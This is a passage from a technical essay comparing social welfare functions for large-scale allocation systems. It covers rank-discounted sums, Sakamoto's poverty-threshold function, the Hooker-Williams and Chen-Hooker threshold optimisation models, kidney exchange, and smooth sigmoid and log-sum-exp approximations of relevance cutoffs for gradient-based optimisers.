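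Replacing a ranking with a choice rule doesn't automatically avoid the impossibility. Fleurbaey and colleagues imagine a menu containing every distribution in their 100-step sequence. The principle of non-aggregation forbids every distribution except the last because the next one is available, and aggregation and replication invariance together forbid the last because the first is available, so nothing on the menu is permissible. Applying the principle of non-aggregation only to menus of two options avoids this result, but not if the rule must also satisfy contraction consistency. Two of the three authors think that a rule must satisfy it.

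They also consider keeping replication invariance and giving absolute priority to people below a poverty line, which is a lexical threshold applied to people's well-being instead of their claims. Such a rule would lower everyone above the line down to the line for the sake of a tiny gain to one person below it.

### Weights that depend on rank

The remaining option is to give up replication invariance, which implies that a plan's merits stay the same when the whole population doubles. Fleurbaey and colleagues find this condition compelling, but they note that it could be doubted because a given degree of inequality may be more alarming in a large population, where more people are disadvantaged.

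Fleurbaey and Tungodden's example of a ranking without replication invariance is the geometric Gini, which gives the best-off position a weight of 1, the second best 2, the third 4, and so on. With n people, the worst-off position has a weight of 2ⁿ⁻¹, 1 more than all the other weights combined, so a gain to the worst off outweighs equal or smaller losses to everyone else.

Copying a population can reverse this ranking. With two people, (3, 10) scores 16 and (5, 5) scores 15. With two copies of each person, (3, 3, 10, 10) scores 66 and (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75.

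A more general version, rank-discounted generalised utilitarianism, lets the designer choose how fast the weights fall:

*V*(*u*) = Σ *ρ*^−(*i*−1) · *g*(*u*₍ᵢ₎), summed from *i* = 1 to *n*.

Here *u*₍₁₎ is the lowest level of well-being, *u*₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on. The function *g* can give extra weight to gains at low levels, and *ρ* is the discount factor. If *ρ* is above 1, the weights add up to less than *ρ*/(*ρ* − 1) however many people there are, so a large enough gain to the worst off can outweigh small losses to everyone else.

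The same property makes the formula fail in large populations. With a discount factor of 1.01, each position counts only about 1 percent less than the one below it, but the thousandth-worst position has a weight of just 0.00005 or so. All the positions beyond it together have a weight of about 0.005, even in a population of 100 million. If *g*(*u*) = *u*, giving each of those nearly 100 million people 200 units would count for less than giving the worst-off person one unit.

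Sakamoto gives a similar example with a million people, all starting at 100, and *g* equal to the square root. Lowering one person to 90 and raising 999,000 others to 300 counts as making things worse. Proposition 5 shows that every discount factor above 1, not just 1.01, violates ratio aggregation once the population is large enough.

A discount factor of 1.01 can also be too weak to protect the worst off. With *g*(*u*) = *u*, the worst-off person has a weight of 1 and everyone else's combined weight approaches 100 as the population grows, so in a large population a gain of 10 to the worst-off person doesn't outweigh losses of 1 to everyone else. For the gain to outweigh the losses however large the population is, *ρ* must be at least 1.1. All positions beyond the hundredth worst then have a combined weight of less than 0.001. A more sharply curved *g* would allow a lower discount factor,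 but by Proposition 5 the formula would still fail ratio aggregation.

The number of unaffected people can also decide the result. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that as the unaffected population grows, geometric rank-discounting comes to agree with a form of leximin. In one of its examples, *N* bystanders are at 100, and the choice is between leaving two other people at 99 each or leaving one at 98 and the other at 1,000. With *ρ* = 1.01 and 1,000 bystanders, the second option scores higher. With 1,200 bystanders, the first scores higher. A system would then give up a gain of 901 for one person to prevent a loss of 1 for another, only because there were 200 more people whom neither option affects.

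### A function that changes with the population

Sakamoto's alternative adds up the shortfalls of everyone below a poverty threshold *θ* and mixes the total with average well-being:

*V*(*u*) = *μ* Σ (*u*ᵢ − *θ*) + (1 − *μ*) · (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ.

The first sum covers only people below *θ*, and the second covers everyone. The mixing weight *μ* is between 0 and 1. The formula combines a total with priority for the badly off, as does the Hooker-Williams function from operations research, which the next section describes.

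The first term doesn't shrink as the population grows, whereas each person's share of the average does. A unit of well-being therefore counts for *μ* + (1 − *μ*)/*n* below the threshold and for (1 − *μ*)/*n* above it.

Two conditions limit *μ*. For minimal non-aggregation, a gain of *α* to one person below the threshold must outweigh a loss of *β* to each of the *n* − 1 others, who are above it:

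*μα* + (1 − *μ*)(*α* − (*n* − 1)*β*)/*n* ≥ 0, so *μ* ≥ ((*n* − 1)*β* − *α*) / ((*n* − 1)(*α* + *β*)).

For ratio aggregation, gains of *γ* to a share *λ* of the population must outweigh a loss of *δ* to one person. The hardest case is when the person who loses is below the threshold and those who gain are above it. Let *q* be the number who gain, which is *λn* rounded up:

−*μδ* + (1 − *μ*)(*qγ* − *δ*)/*n* ≥ 0, so *μ* ≤ (*qγ* − *δ*) / ((*n* − 1)*δ* + *qγ*).

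In a large population, the lower limit is close to *β*/(*α* + *β*) and the upper limit is close to *λγ*/(*δ* + *λγ*). With gains of 10, losses of 1, a required share of 5 percent and 100 million people, *μ* can be anywhere from about 1/11 to about 1/3.

Sakamoto's condition for a suitable *μ* to exist, that the two principles use the same large gain and the same small loss, is not quite sufficient. In a large population, the lower limit on *μ* is below the upper one only if *β*² ≤ *λα*². For gains of 10 and losses of 1, the required share must therefore be at least 1 percent. If a designer wanted large gains to half a percent of the population to outweigh one small loss, no value of *μ* would be permitted. No other social welfare function would help, because the 121 groups in the proof of Proposition 1 would take up only 60.5 percent of the population, so the contradiction would return.

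Suppose the designer sets *μ* to 0.2. Among 100 million people, a unit below the threshold then counts for 25,000,001 times as much as a unit above it. Ratio aggregation still holds, since five million people gaining 10 each outweigh one person's loss of 1. But the system would reject a programme that gave two million people above the threshold 10 units each if one person below it would lose 1. Even at the lowest permitted value of *μ*, about a million people would have to gain 10 each to outweigh that loss. For a national health service, this is far from the judgment that enough serious benefits can outweigh one smaller loss.

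The function also protects people according to how badly off they are, regardless of what is at stake for them. Below the threshold it is a plain sum, so enough headaches among the badly off can outweigh a life, although headaches among the well off cannot. If *θ* is 50, saving someone who would otherwise be at 0 and bringing them to 100 counts for about 50 units at the higher rate, which is less than curing 5,001 headaches worth 0.01 each among people who remain below the threshold.

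Sakamoto raises another objection with an imaginary nation called Omelas. With *μ* at 0.2 and the threshold at 0, if one person's well-being falls from 0 to −100 and everyone else's rises from 100 to 200, the first term falls by 20 and the second rises by almost 80. The function therefore ranks the change as an improvement. Sakamoto suggests capping how much any one person's well-being can add to the average, but acknowledges that large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

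Nakada and Sakamoto (2024), in *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, show that there is little room for a better formula when the population is fixed. They require anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and convexity. Convexity means that if *u* is at least as good as *v*, so is any weighted average of the two. Every complete ranking that satisfies these conditions either follows a sum of transformed well-being, apart from ties, or gives absolute priority to people below some threshold. Sakamoto's function is of the first kind at any given population size. It stops small losses from outweighing a large gain only because its weights are set so that the population is always too small for those losses to add up to more than the gain.

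### From a trial of thousands to a population of millions

Population size barely affects the permitted range for *μ*, but it greatly changes the function's trade-offs. The table uses the same constants as before, with *μ* at 0.2.

| Population | Permitted range of *μ* | Units above the threshold that equal one unit below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.090 to 0.333 | 251 |
| 1 million | 0.091 to 0.333 | 250,001 |
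| 100 million | 0.091 to 0.333 | 25,000,001 |

A developer could run a trial with 1,000 people, find the decisions reasonable, and deploy the system nationally with the same value of *μ*. One person's unit below the threshold would then count for about 100,000 times as many units above it as it did in the trial.

The developer could instead keep the ratio of 251 from the trial. The objective would then be an ordinary weighted sum with the same weights at any scale, but it would no longer satisfy minimal non-aggregation. A gain of 10 below the threshold would be worth 2,510 units above it, so 2,511 well-off people losing 1 each would outweigh it. The trial couldn't have revealed this, because at most 999 people could lose in it.

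The designer also has to decide which population *n* counts. Suppose a programme would give 50,000 people above the threshold 10 units each, a total of 500,000, and one person below it would lose 1. A regional system serving one million people would approve the programme, because the loss would count as 250,001. A national system serving 100 million would reject it. If the national system processed applications in batches of 1,000 and used the batch size as *n*, it would apply the trial's ratio of 251 and lose the protection that the larger *n* provides. The designer therefore has to specify the reference population explicitly and keep it separate from the batch size.

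Sakamoto's function is fairly easy to test at the right scale. People whom neither option affects add the same amount to both scores, so a developer can set *n* to 100 million and run the test with only the people affected. A test of a rank-discounted sum has to include a realistic distribution of well-being for the whole population, because the weight on each affected person depends on how many unaffected people are worse off than they are.

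## Threshold welfare functions in mathematical optimisation

Sakamoto's function adds to an average extra weight for the badly off. Operations researchers, who build mathematical models for planning, have developed functions that instead switch between raising the worst-off person's well-being and maximising total well-being. A single parameter, Δ, sets the point at which they switch.

### Two criteria for two people

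*Equity in health* (Williams and Cookson, 2000) measures health by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a person can expect over a lifetime, where one QALY is a year in full health. It proposes two criteria for dividing health between two people. *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) calls these the utility threshold and the equity threshold.

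The utility-threshold criterion helps the worse-off person unless this sacrifices too much of the total. As a formula,

*F*(*u*₁, *u*₂) = 2 min(*u*₁, *u*₂) + Δ if the two levels differ by Δ or less, and *u*₁ + *u*₂ otherwise.

The added Δ stops the score from jumping where the formula switches. If Δ is 10, levels of 50 and 60 score 110 under either formula. Moving from (50, 55) to (49, 59) lowers the score from 110 to 108, even though the total rises by 3. Moving from (50, 55) to (49, 65) raises the score to 114. The gap between the two people is then larger than Δ, so the better-off person's gain counts.

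The equity-threshold criterion does the reverse. It maximises the total while the two levels are close, and helps the worse-off person once the gap exceeds Δ.

### From two people to a population

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, extend the utility-threshold criterion to *n* people:

*F*(*u*) = (*n* − 1)Δ + *n* · *u*ₘᵢₙ + Σ max(0, *u*ᵢ − *u*ₘᵢₙ − Δ),

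where *u*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest level. With two people, the first two terms come to Δ + 2*u*ₘᵢₙ. If the levels are within Δ of each other, the sum at the end is zero and the first line of the two-person formula remains. If the better-off person is more than Δ ahead, the sum adds their level minus *u*ₘᵢₙ and Δ, which leaves *u*₁ + *u*₂.

With more people, the function counts everyone within Δ of the worst-off person at that person's level, and everyone else at their own level. If only one person is worst off, one more unit for them therefore counts once for each person within Δ, including themselves.

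A person counts as disadvantaged if their welfare is at most Δ above the lowest level. The function is a plain sum when Δ is zero and maximin when Δ exceeds every possible gap. Hooker and Williams suggest working out the allocations that several values of Δ would produce in typical scenarios, asking the people concerned which they prefer, and applying the chosen value to every budget. They considered adding a multiple of the lowest level to the total instead, but thought any particular multiple would be hard to justify.

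### Which gains add up

If the worst-off person's welfare doesn't change, gains inside the band count for nothing, however many people receive them, while gains beyond it add up one for one. This resembles partial aggregation and gives the right verdicts in a simple case.

Here the example strengths are losses for people who would otherwise be at 100. The system can save one person from death and leave *N* others with an ailment of size *h*, or cure the *N* and let the one die. If *h* is no larger than Δ, saving the life scores higher for every *N*. If *h* is larger, curing the *N* scores higher once *N* − 1 exceeds (100 − *h*)/(*h* − Δ). The table shows how many cases it takes to outweigh the death.

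| Ailment | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe impairment | 10 | 11 | 91 |
| Mild impairment | 84 | No number | No number |
| Headache | 10,001 | No number | No number |

A Δ of 2 matches the judgments about paralysis and headaches almost exactly. But it also means that no number of mild impairments can outweigh a severe one, so the function has the same gap as a fixed lexical line. Like any single score, it must violate one of Tomlin's relations.

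### Levels of well-being instead of claims

A relevance cutoff compares how much people stand to gain, whereas the Hooker-Williams function compares how well off they end up, so the two can lead to very different choices. Suppose Δ is 50, and the system can either cure a headache in one person at welfare level 20 or relieve severe impairments in ten people at 40, raising each of them to 51.

Curing the headache raises the lowest level to 20.01 and the score from 720 to 720.11. Treating the ten leaves the score at 720, because they stay inside the band. Maximising the function therefore means curing the headache, even if ten million people had severe impairments. With a relevance cutoff of 0.1, the headache doesn't count, so treating the ten scores 110 and curing the headache scores 0. The headache still wouldn't count if being badly off made the claim a hundred times stronger, because its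 strength would be 1 and it needs 1.1 to count.

A designer could avoid this result by setting each person's level at 100 minus the strength of their unmet claim. If untreated, each of the ten would be at 89 and the person with the headache at 99.99, so maximising the function would mean treating the ten. This bases the comparison on claims, but doesn't solve the next two problems.

The first arises when treatment saves a life without restoring full health. If the patient would survive at a level of 50 while everyone else is near 100, the patient is still far below the others, so the function reduces to a plain sum. When Δ is 2, relieving 5,001 headaches then outweighs saving the patient's life.

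The second arises when someone else will be at the bottom whatever the system does. Suppose one patient is dying and beyond help, and another could return to full health. The lowest level is 0 under both plans, so saving the second patient counts only for the 98 units of their gain beyond the band. 9,801 headaches are then enough to outweigh this patient's life, fewer than under a plain sum. A population of ten million will nearly always include somebody the system can't help, so this is the normal case for a large allocator.

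Chen and Hooker found that, in practice, a few parties often face tight limits on what they can receive. In these cases, the function gives the most constrained party as much as possible and then gives little weight to the other disadvantaged parties.

### The flat region

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) illustrates the underlying fault with three people and a Δ of 3. If the worst-off person is at 0, the other two can be anywhere from 0 to 3 without changing the score, so (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3) both score 6. A solver may return any of these allocations, and in a large population they can differ for millions of people.

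Adding a tiny multiple of the total breaks the ties in favour of the largest sum, regardless of how that sum is distributed. It also does not remove a stranger result. With the worst off at 20 and Δ at 50, raising one person from 80 to 81 adds 1 to the score, whereas raising a million people from 30 to 60 adds nothing.

For the same reason, the function violates the Pigou-Dalton principle when there are more than two people. With Δ at 3, moving one unit from the best-off person to the middle one changes (0, 1, 5) into (0, 2, 4) and lowers the score from 8 to 7. Chen and Hooker prove that the function satisfies a weaker condition, which covers only transfers that take equal shares from everyone above some rank and give equal shares to everyone below another, so that the worst-off person always receives a share.

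### Maximising a sequence of functions

Chen and Hooker's remedy is to replace maximin with leximin, which they call leximax, and to apply it in steps. The first step maximises the Hooker-Williams function and fixes the level of the worst-off person in the solution. Step *k* then maximises

*F*ₖ(*u*) = (*n* − *k* + 1) · min(*u*₍₁₎ + Δ, *u*₍ₖ₎) + Σ max(0, *u*₍ᵢ₎ − *u*₍₁₎ − Δ), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

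where *u*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th-lowest level. Each step gives the next person up a weight of *n* − *k* + 1 and then fixes their level too. The process stops when the next person is outside the band, and that step's solution settles everyone else's level by maximising the total.

This deals with the patient who is beyond help. The first step fixes that patient at 0, and the second then gives priority to the patient who can be saved. No number of headaches outweighs this second patient's life, but twelve severe impairments still do when Δ is 2.

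The procedure can go wrong when patients are tied, however. If the first step's solution leaves both patients at 0, either one counts as the worst off. If the program picks the treatable patient, it fixes that patient's level at 0, so no later step can save them. A designer could prevent this by having the program first fix the levels it can't raise.

The sequence doesn't help the patient who would survive at 50, because if there are enough headaches that could be relieved instead, the first step leaves this patient at 0 and later steps can't change that.

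### The equity threshold in a large population

Williams and Cookson's other criterion handles both patients better. A natural version for *n* people adds up the lower of each person's own level and *u*ₘᵢₙ + Δ. Δ now has to be large. If it is 95 and someone beyond help is at 0, nothing above 95 counts for anyone. No number of headaches or mild impairments among otherwise healthy people then outweighs a life, even if the patient survives at only 50, but 16 severe impairments outweigh a full recovery.

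But minor complaints can still outweigh a life if the people who have them are below the cap. If they are at 70, for example, 9,501 headaches are enough. Any gain to the worst-off person also has a very large effect on the score, because it raises the cap for everyone above it. With ten million people above the cap, relieving that person's headache adds 100,000 to the score, more than treating 9,000 severe impairments among people below the cap. The cap also gives the system no reason to treat an otherwise healthy person's mild impairment, even with money left over, unless the designer adds a tie-breaker.

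*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that both kinds of threshold can ignore the position of disadvantaged people other than the very worst off. It also reports that a linear programme can maximise the equity-threshold function, while the utility-threshold function needs a mixed-integer programme, which is usually harder to solve. This is because the first function takes the lower of two linear expressions for each person, which keeps it concave, while the second takes the higher one and so can have several separate peaks.

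### Formulation and running times

Hooker and Williams's mixed-integer programme has one yes-or-no variable, *δ*ᵢ, for each person. It maximises *z* subject to

- *z* ≤ (*n* − 1)Δ + Σ *v*ᵢ
- *u*ᵢ − Δ ≤ *v*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ − Δ*δ*ᵢ
- *w* ≤ *v*ᵢ ≤ *w* + (*M* − Δ)*δ*ᵢ
- *u*ᵢ ≥ 0, and *δ*ᵢ is 0 or 1,

together with the budget and any other limits. Here *w* stands for the lowest level and *v*ᵢ for what person *i* contributes. If *δ*ᵢ is 0, the third line makes *v*ᵢ equal to *w*, so the person counts at the worst-off level. If *δ*ᵢ is 1, the second line makes *v*ᵢ equal to *u*ᵢ − Δ. The constant *M* limits the gap between any two people, so on a scale from 0 to 100 it can be 100. The programme thus avoids the huge weights that cause trouble for a lexicographic objective.

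Hooker and Williams prove that the formulation is "sharp", meaning that letting each *δ*ᵢ take fractional values gives the tightest possible linear approximation. This speeds up the search, but the guarantee may not hold once the designer adds a budget.

A model can also treat people in groups whose members all get the same benefit, multiplying each group's contribution by its size. The running time then depends mainly on the number of groups. Hooker and Williams report solving problems with a thousand groups or more in a few seconds. Chen and Hooker's sequence takes longer because it may need as many optimisations as there are groups. They tested it on a desktop computer with two problems:

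- In a health-care problem with 33 patient groups, a run for one value of Δ almost always took less than half a second.
- In a disaster-planning problem, the model chose among 25 or 50 possible shelter sites and assigned 50 neighbourhoods to them. No run took more than 18 seconds, and most took less than 10.

These problems are far smaller than one with millions of separate claims. An allocator at that scale would have to group its applicants, or solve a very large integer programme once for each person in the band.

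The function can work alongside a machine-learning system. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes how a trained model predicts outcomes, such as each applicant's chance of repaying a mortgage, and an optimiser uses the predictions to decide who gets what.

### What the functions chose

The health-care problem covers treatments such as pacemakers, heart bypass surgery and kidney dialysis. Either all members of a group receive its treatment or none do. The table shows the average QALYs per patient for several values of Δ. Both methods break ties by the total.

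| Δ in QALYs | Hooker-Williams function | Chen and Hooker's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| 1 | 7.54 | 7.23 |
| 6 | 7.06 | 7.10 |
| 10 | 7.06 | 6.61 |
| 14 | 7.03 | 5.94 |
| 16 | 7.19 | 6.31 |

Under the single function, the average recovers at high values of Δ. Almost everyone is then in the band, so beyond protecting the very worst off, the function leaves the allocation to the tie-breaker, which maximises the total. The sequence continues to give weight to the other badly off groups. It funds dialysis from a Δ of only 0.3. At high values it stops funding pacemakers, even though they are cheap, because the patients who need them are the best off without treatment. Chen and Hooker caution that the cost and clinical data are out of date, so the results aren't recommendations.

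The chosen plan can also change abruptly. Under the Hooker-Williams function, raising Δ from 5.59 to 5.60, a difference worth less than four days in full health, ends all double and triple bypass surgery and extends dialysis to six more groups. The scores are continuous in people's well-being, unlike those of a relevance cutoff, but a small change can still alter which of two very different plans scores higher.

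In the shelter problem, the worst-off neighbourhoods were far from every possible site, so their position soon stopped improving as Δ rose. Their residents are a practical example of people at the bottom whom the system can't help much. Under the sequence, several other disadvantaged neighbourhoods gained, while better-placed ones became somewhat worse off.

### Kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, either in closed cycles or in chains that begin with a donor who has no paired patient. Maximising the number of transplants tends to leave out highly sensitised patients, whose bodies would reject most kidneys. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) adapts the Hooker-Williams function to give these patients priority while limiting the reduction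 in total transplants.

A rule's efficiency loss is the share of the maximum total benefit that it gives up. Under strict priority for sensitised patients, the loss can reach 95 percent in the worst case if, for example, chains can have up to 20 transplants. The proposed threshold rule gives sensitised patients priority when the total benefits to the two classes differ by Δ or less, and otherwise maximises the overall total. With two classes, this rule's loss is never more than 2Δ divided by the maximum total benefit.

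McElfresh and Dickerson tested the rule on data from 314 real exchanges run by the United Network for Organ Sharing between 2010 and 2016. They varied the maximum length of chains and the probability that a planned transplant would succeed. With Δ at a tenth of the maximum total, the loss always stayed within the guaranteed limit of 20 percent. But when planned transplants were likely to fail, the rule gave sensitised patients nothing in the worst case. An alternative rule guaranteed these patients at least a tenth of the most they could have received, but its worst-case loss grew as transplants became less likely to succeed.

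The rule compares class totals, so a large gap may only mean that one class has more patients. Once the gap exceeds Δ, the rule gives sensitised patients no extra weight, even if they are falling further behind. A designer using the rule in a national allocator would need to compare per-person averages, or the smaller class could lose its priority only because it is small.

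## Smooth approximations to thresholds and cutoffs

Hooker and Williams represent the bend in their function with a yes-or-no variable for each person and optimise it with an integer solver. Many AI systems use gradient-based optimisation instead. The optimiser calculates the slope of the objective with respect to each quantity it can adjust, such as a dose, a share of a budget or a setting in a neural network. It then moves every quantity a little in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats.

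A hard relevance cutoff gives this method little usable slope. Suppose a partial treatment would satisfy a claim of strength 9.9 against a competing death. With a cutoff of 0.1, the claim has zero weight, and a slightly higher dose doesn't change that. The slope is therefore zero and gives no sign that the claim will count in full at a strength of 10. At the cutoff itself, the slope is undefined. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy of replacing the hard function with a "soft surrogate", which is continuous, has a usable slope over the range that matters, and approaches the original function as a softness setting goes to zero. More softness gives more useful slopes but approximates the rule less closely.

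### A gate for the relevance test

Let *ρ* be the ratio of a claim's strength to that of its anchor. The hard rule gives the claim a weight of 0 if *ρ* is below the cutoff *c*, and 1 otherwise. The standard replacement is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

*r*(*ρ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ρ* − *c*)/*w*)).

The width *w* controls how gradual the change is. The weight is exactly one half at the cutoff. When *w* is 0.02, a claim's weight against a death rises from 0.1 at a strength of about 5.6 to 0.9 at about 14.4.

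### A soft anchor

The anchor is a maximum, and its slope also jumps when a different person's claim becomes the strongest. The usual smooth version is log-sum-exp:

*t*(*s*) = (1/*κ*) · log(exp(*κs*₁) + … + exp(*κs*ₙ)),

where *κ* is the sharpness. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) gives a short proof of its accuracy. The sum inside the logarithm is at least exp(*κ* · max) and at most *n* times that, so the result is never below the true maximum and never more than (log *n*)/*κ* above it. *RIMS* (2026), which uses the function to train language models, adds a second limit of ((*n* − 1)/*κ*) · exp(−*κδ*), where *δ* is the gap between the two largest values. One death far above every other claim therefore causes almost no error. Ties and large crowds cause most of it.

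With a sharpness of 1, the soft anchor rises from 100 to just over 110 when 22,027 people are dying. This moves the cutoff above 11, so severe impairments stop passing the relevance test just because more people are dying. Many weak claims can also raise the anchor. If a batch contains ten million headaches and its strongest claim is one mild impairment, the soft anchor is about 16, although nobody has a claim above 1.2.

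A sharpness of 20 corrects both cases but still fails in a batch that contains only headaches, ten million of them. The anchor is then about 0.82, and the cutoff of 0.08 excludes every headache. Because relevance depends on ratios, it is better to apply log-sum-exp to the logarithms of the strengths, which turns the error into a percentage. With a sharpness of 250, the soft anchor is at most 7.7 percent too high for 100 million people, so severe impairments stay relevant to death and mild impairments stay relevant to severe ones.

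Log-sum-exp can exceed the maximum by as much as log *n*, and other equally smooth functions cannot do much better. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) proves that any such function that never falls below the maximum must exceed it somewhere by about 0.81 log *n* when *n* is large. "Equally smooth" means that when each claim changes by at most some small amount, the slopes change by at most that amount in total. Relaxing this requirement allows much smaller errors. Sparsemax, described in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024), is never more than half a unit too high, however many people there are.

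### Shortfalls and the worst-off

Sakamoto's function counts each person's shortfall below a poverty line. The shortfall is zero above the line and rises steadily below it, so it has a kink at the line instead of a jump. The softplus function rounds off the kink by replacing max(0, *x*) with *τ* · log(1 + exp(*x*/*τ*)), where *τ* is the softness. Its slope is a sigmoid, so people above the line get a small part of the extra weight meant for people below it.

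That small part can be far too large in a big population. Take 100 million people, a line at 50 and a mixing weight of 0.2. In the exact function, a gain of 10 to one person below the line outweighs a loss of 1 to everyone above it. With a softplus of softness 1, the same loss to only about 128,000 people at a level of 60 outweighs the gain. The softplus adds only a trace of extra weight that far up, but the intended weight is so small that the trace exceeds it. Blondel and Roulet's "sparseplus" avoids this because it bends only within one unit of the line and is exact everywhere else. The objective still has a slope for people further above the line, because their well-being also counts in the average.

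A soft minimum, for rules that favour the worst-off person, is minus the soft maximum of the negated levels. It can be too low by up to (log *n*)/*κ*. The logarithm on the outside doesn't change which allocation scores highest, so *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) drops it. What remains is

maximise −Σ exp(−*κu*ᵢ),

which is a plain sum of transformed well-being. Under the exact minimum, no number of headaches among otherwise healthy people can outweigh a death. With a sharpness of 0.1 about 22 million can, and so can 10,990 severe impairments.

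### Gradual relevance as a moral view

The sigmoid is a computational device, but Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, defends the moral view that a claim's weight falls gradually to zero. In Mann's illustration, a headache counts for something against the loss of either a fingertip or a whole finger, but it might have more weight against the loss of the fingertip.

Under a sharp cutoff, the headache would have the same weight in both comparisons if it were relevant in both. Walen's version is somewhat plausible here, since it is odd for a rule about the distance between claims to give that distance no effect until it is decisive.

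*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) mentions a variant in which a claim's weight falls faster than its strength, but the claim always remains relevant, even to much stronger ones. If every strength is squared, for example, it takes 83 severe impairments, 6,945 mild ones, or just over 100 million headaches to outweigh a death. Francis counts this variant as full aggregation. Its curve looks much like Walen's on a graph, and the only important difference is that Walen's reaches zero.

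Gradual weights don't remove the structural problems of relevance views either. Mann assumes a sharp cutoff for simplicity but notes that the arguments about larger menus apply equally to Walen's model.

### Why enough headaches always win

Suppose an objective scores each option by adding up the weighted claims it satisfies. One option satisfies a single strong claim, which contributes *v*. The other satisfies *N* weak claims, each of which contributes at least *ε*, a positive constant that does not depend on *N*. The second option scores at least *Nε*, which is higher than *v* whenever *N* is greater than *v*/*ε*, so some finite number of weak claims outweighs the strong one.

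*Quantifying Harm* (2022) makes the same point about adding up harms. If a moderate headache involves any positive amount of harm, enough headaches involve more harm than one premature death. Similarly, no sum of strictly increasing functions of well-being can satisfy Sakamoto's strong non-aggregation principle. A fixed loss to a person at a given level of well-being lowers the sum by a positive amount, so enough such losses outweigh any single gain.

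The sigmoid gate meets the conditions of the proof. Its weight is lowest at a ratio of zero, where it equals 1/(1 + exp(*c*/*w*)). For a cutoff *c* of 0.1 and a width *w* of 0.02, this minimum is about 0.0067. The minimum doesn't depend on the anchor, so a soft anchor that rises with the size of the crowd can't push the weight below it.

A finite score avoids the conclusion only if the weight of a weak claim is exactly zero, or shrinks fast enough as the group grows that the group's total stays bounded. Making the sigmoid steeper does neither, though it can raise the crossover number beyond the number of people alive.

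### The leak in numbers

The table gives crossover numbers for the example strengths. The sigmoid has a width of 0.02.

| Weaker claim against stronger | Weight under the sigmoid | Plain sum | Hard cutoff | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe impairment against death | 0.62 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Mild impairment against death | 0.012 | 84 | No number | 6,871 |
| Headache against death | 0.0067 | 10,001 | No number | About 1.49 million |
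| Mild against severe impairment | 0.61 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The sigmoid gives some weight to claims that should have none and too little to claims that are only just relevant. The second error reduces the total for ten severe impairments from 110 to 68, so they no longer outweigh a death.

The leak is serious for mild impairments. In a country of 100 million people where one in ten has a mild impairment, treating all of them would count as much as saving 1,455 lives. For headaches, the group must be much larger, but it is still well within the size of a national population.

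A small correction removes most of the weight that the sigmoid gives to headaches. The designer subtracts the sigmoid's value at a ratio of zero (the floor) and rescales the result so that the strongest claims still have a weight of 1. The crossover number for headaches then rises from 1.5 million to about 300 million, because the floor made up nearly all of a headache's weight. For mild impairments it rises only from 6,871 to about 15,200, because the floor made up a little over half of their weight.

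### How narrow the gate has to be

For ten severe impairments to outweigh a death, their weight must exceed 100/110. This requires exp(−0.01/*w*) to be below 0.1, so *w* must be less than 0.01/log 10, or about 0.0043. At that width the leak is too small to matter for 100 million people, so it restores every intended verdict against a death. Ten mild impairments must also outweigh a severe one. Their ratio of 0.109 is slightly closer to the cutoff, so the same calculation gives a stricter limit of about 0.0038. A width of 0.0037 therefore restores all the intended verdicts in the table.

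The limit from the leak itself is different. If *N* people have claims with a ratio *ρ* below the cutoff, their total stays below the anchor when

*w* < (*c* − *ρ*) / log(*Nρ* − 1),

provided that *Nρ* is greater than 2. The population appears only inside the logarithm. The next table shows the widest sigmoid that prevents a whole population of identical claims from outweighing one death.

| Population | Headaches (0.01) | Mild impairments (1.2) | Claims of 9.9 |
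|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0217 | 0.0094 | 0.000087 |
| 100 million | 0.0108 | 0.0063 | 0.000062 |
| 10 billion | 0.0072 | 0.0047 | 0.000048 |

Increasing the number of people from 100 million to 10 billion narrows the permitted width for mild impairments by only a quarter. A similar relationship holds in language models, which use soft attention to weight different parts of a text. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) shows that the sharpness sufficient to imitate an all-or-nothing choice grows with the logarithm of the text's length and increases as the gap between the best match and the rest narrows.

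The last column is less encouraging because the permitted width shrinks with the gap *c* − *ρ*, which is tiny near the cutoff. At a width of 0.0037, 24 claims of strength 9.9 still outweigh a death, and so do about 2,800 claims of strength 8. With 100 million people, ailments of any strength from about 4.4 up to the cutoff can outweigh a death if enough people have them. The examples don't show this because none of their strengths fall between 1.2 and 11, but real ailments would have strengths throughout that range.

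A narrower gate is steeper, because the sigmoid's greatest slope is 1/(4*w*), which is 12.5 at a width of 0.02 and about 68 at 0.0037. When a million claims are weighed against a death, raising each claim from 9.99 to 10.01 adds about 145,000 to the total at a width of 0.0037, compared with 20,000 in a plain sum and more than ten million under the hard cutoff. The steeper gate therefore still removes nearly all of the jump, but it makes the objective about seven times as sensitive as a plain sum near the cutoff.

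For even weaker claims, the slope is almost zero. A claim of strength 5 against a death has about 0.00002 times the slope it would have in a plain sum. The slope is still positive, but it would have little effect on an optimiser using ordinary step sizes and noisy data.

### Gates that reach exactly zero

The steep sigmoid has almost no slope far below the cutoff anyway, so a designer may prefer a gate that is exactly zero there, such as Blondel and Roulet's "sparse sigmoid". With a ramp of half-width *h*, the weight is 0 for ratios below *c* − *h*, 1 for ratios above *c* + *h*, and rises linearly in between.

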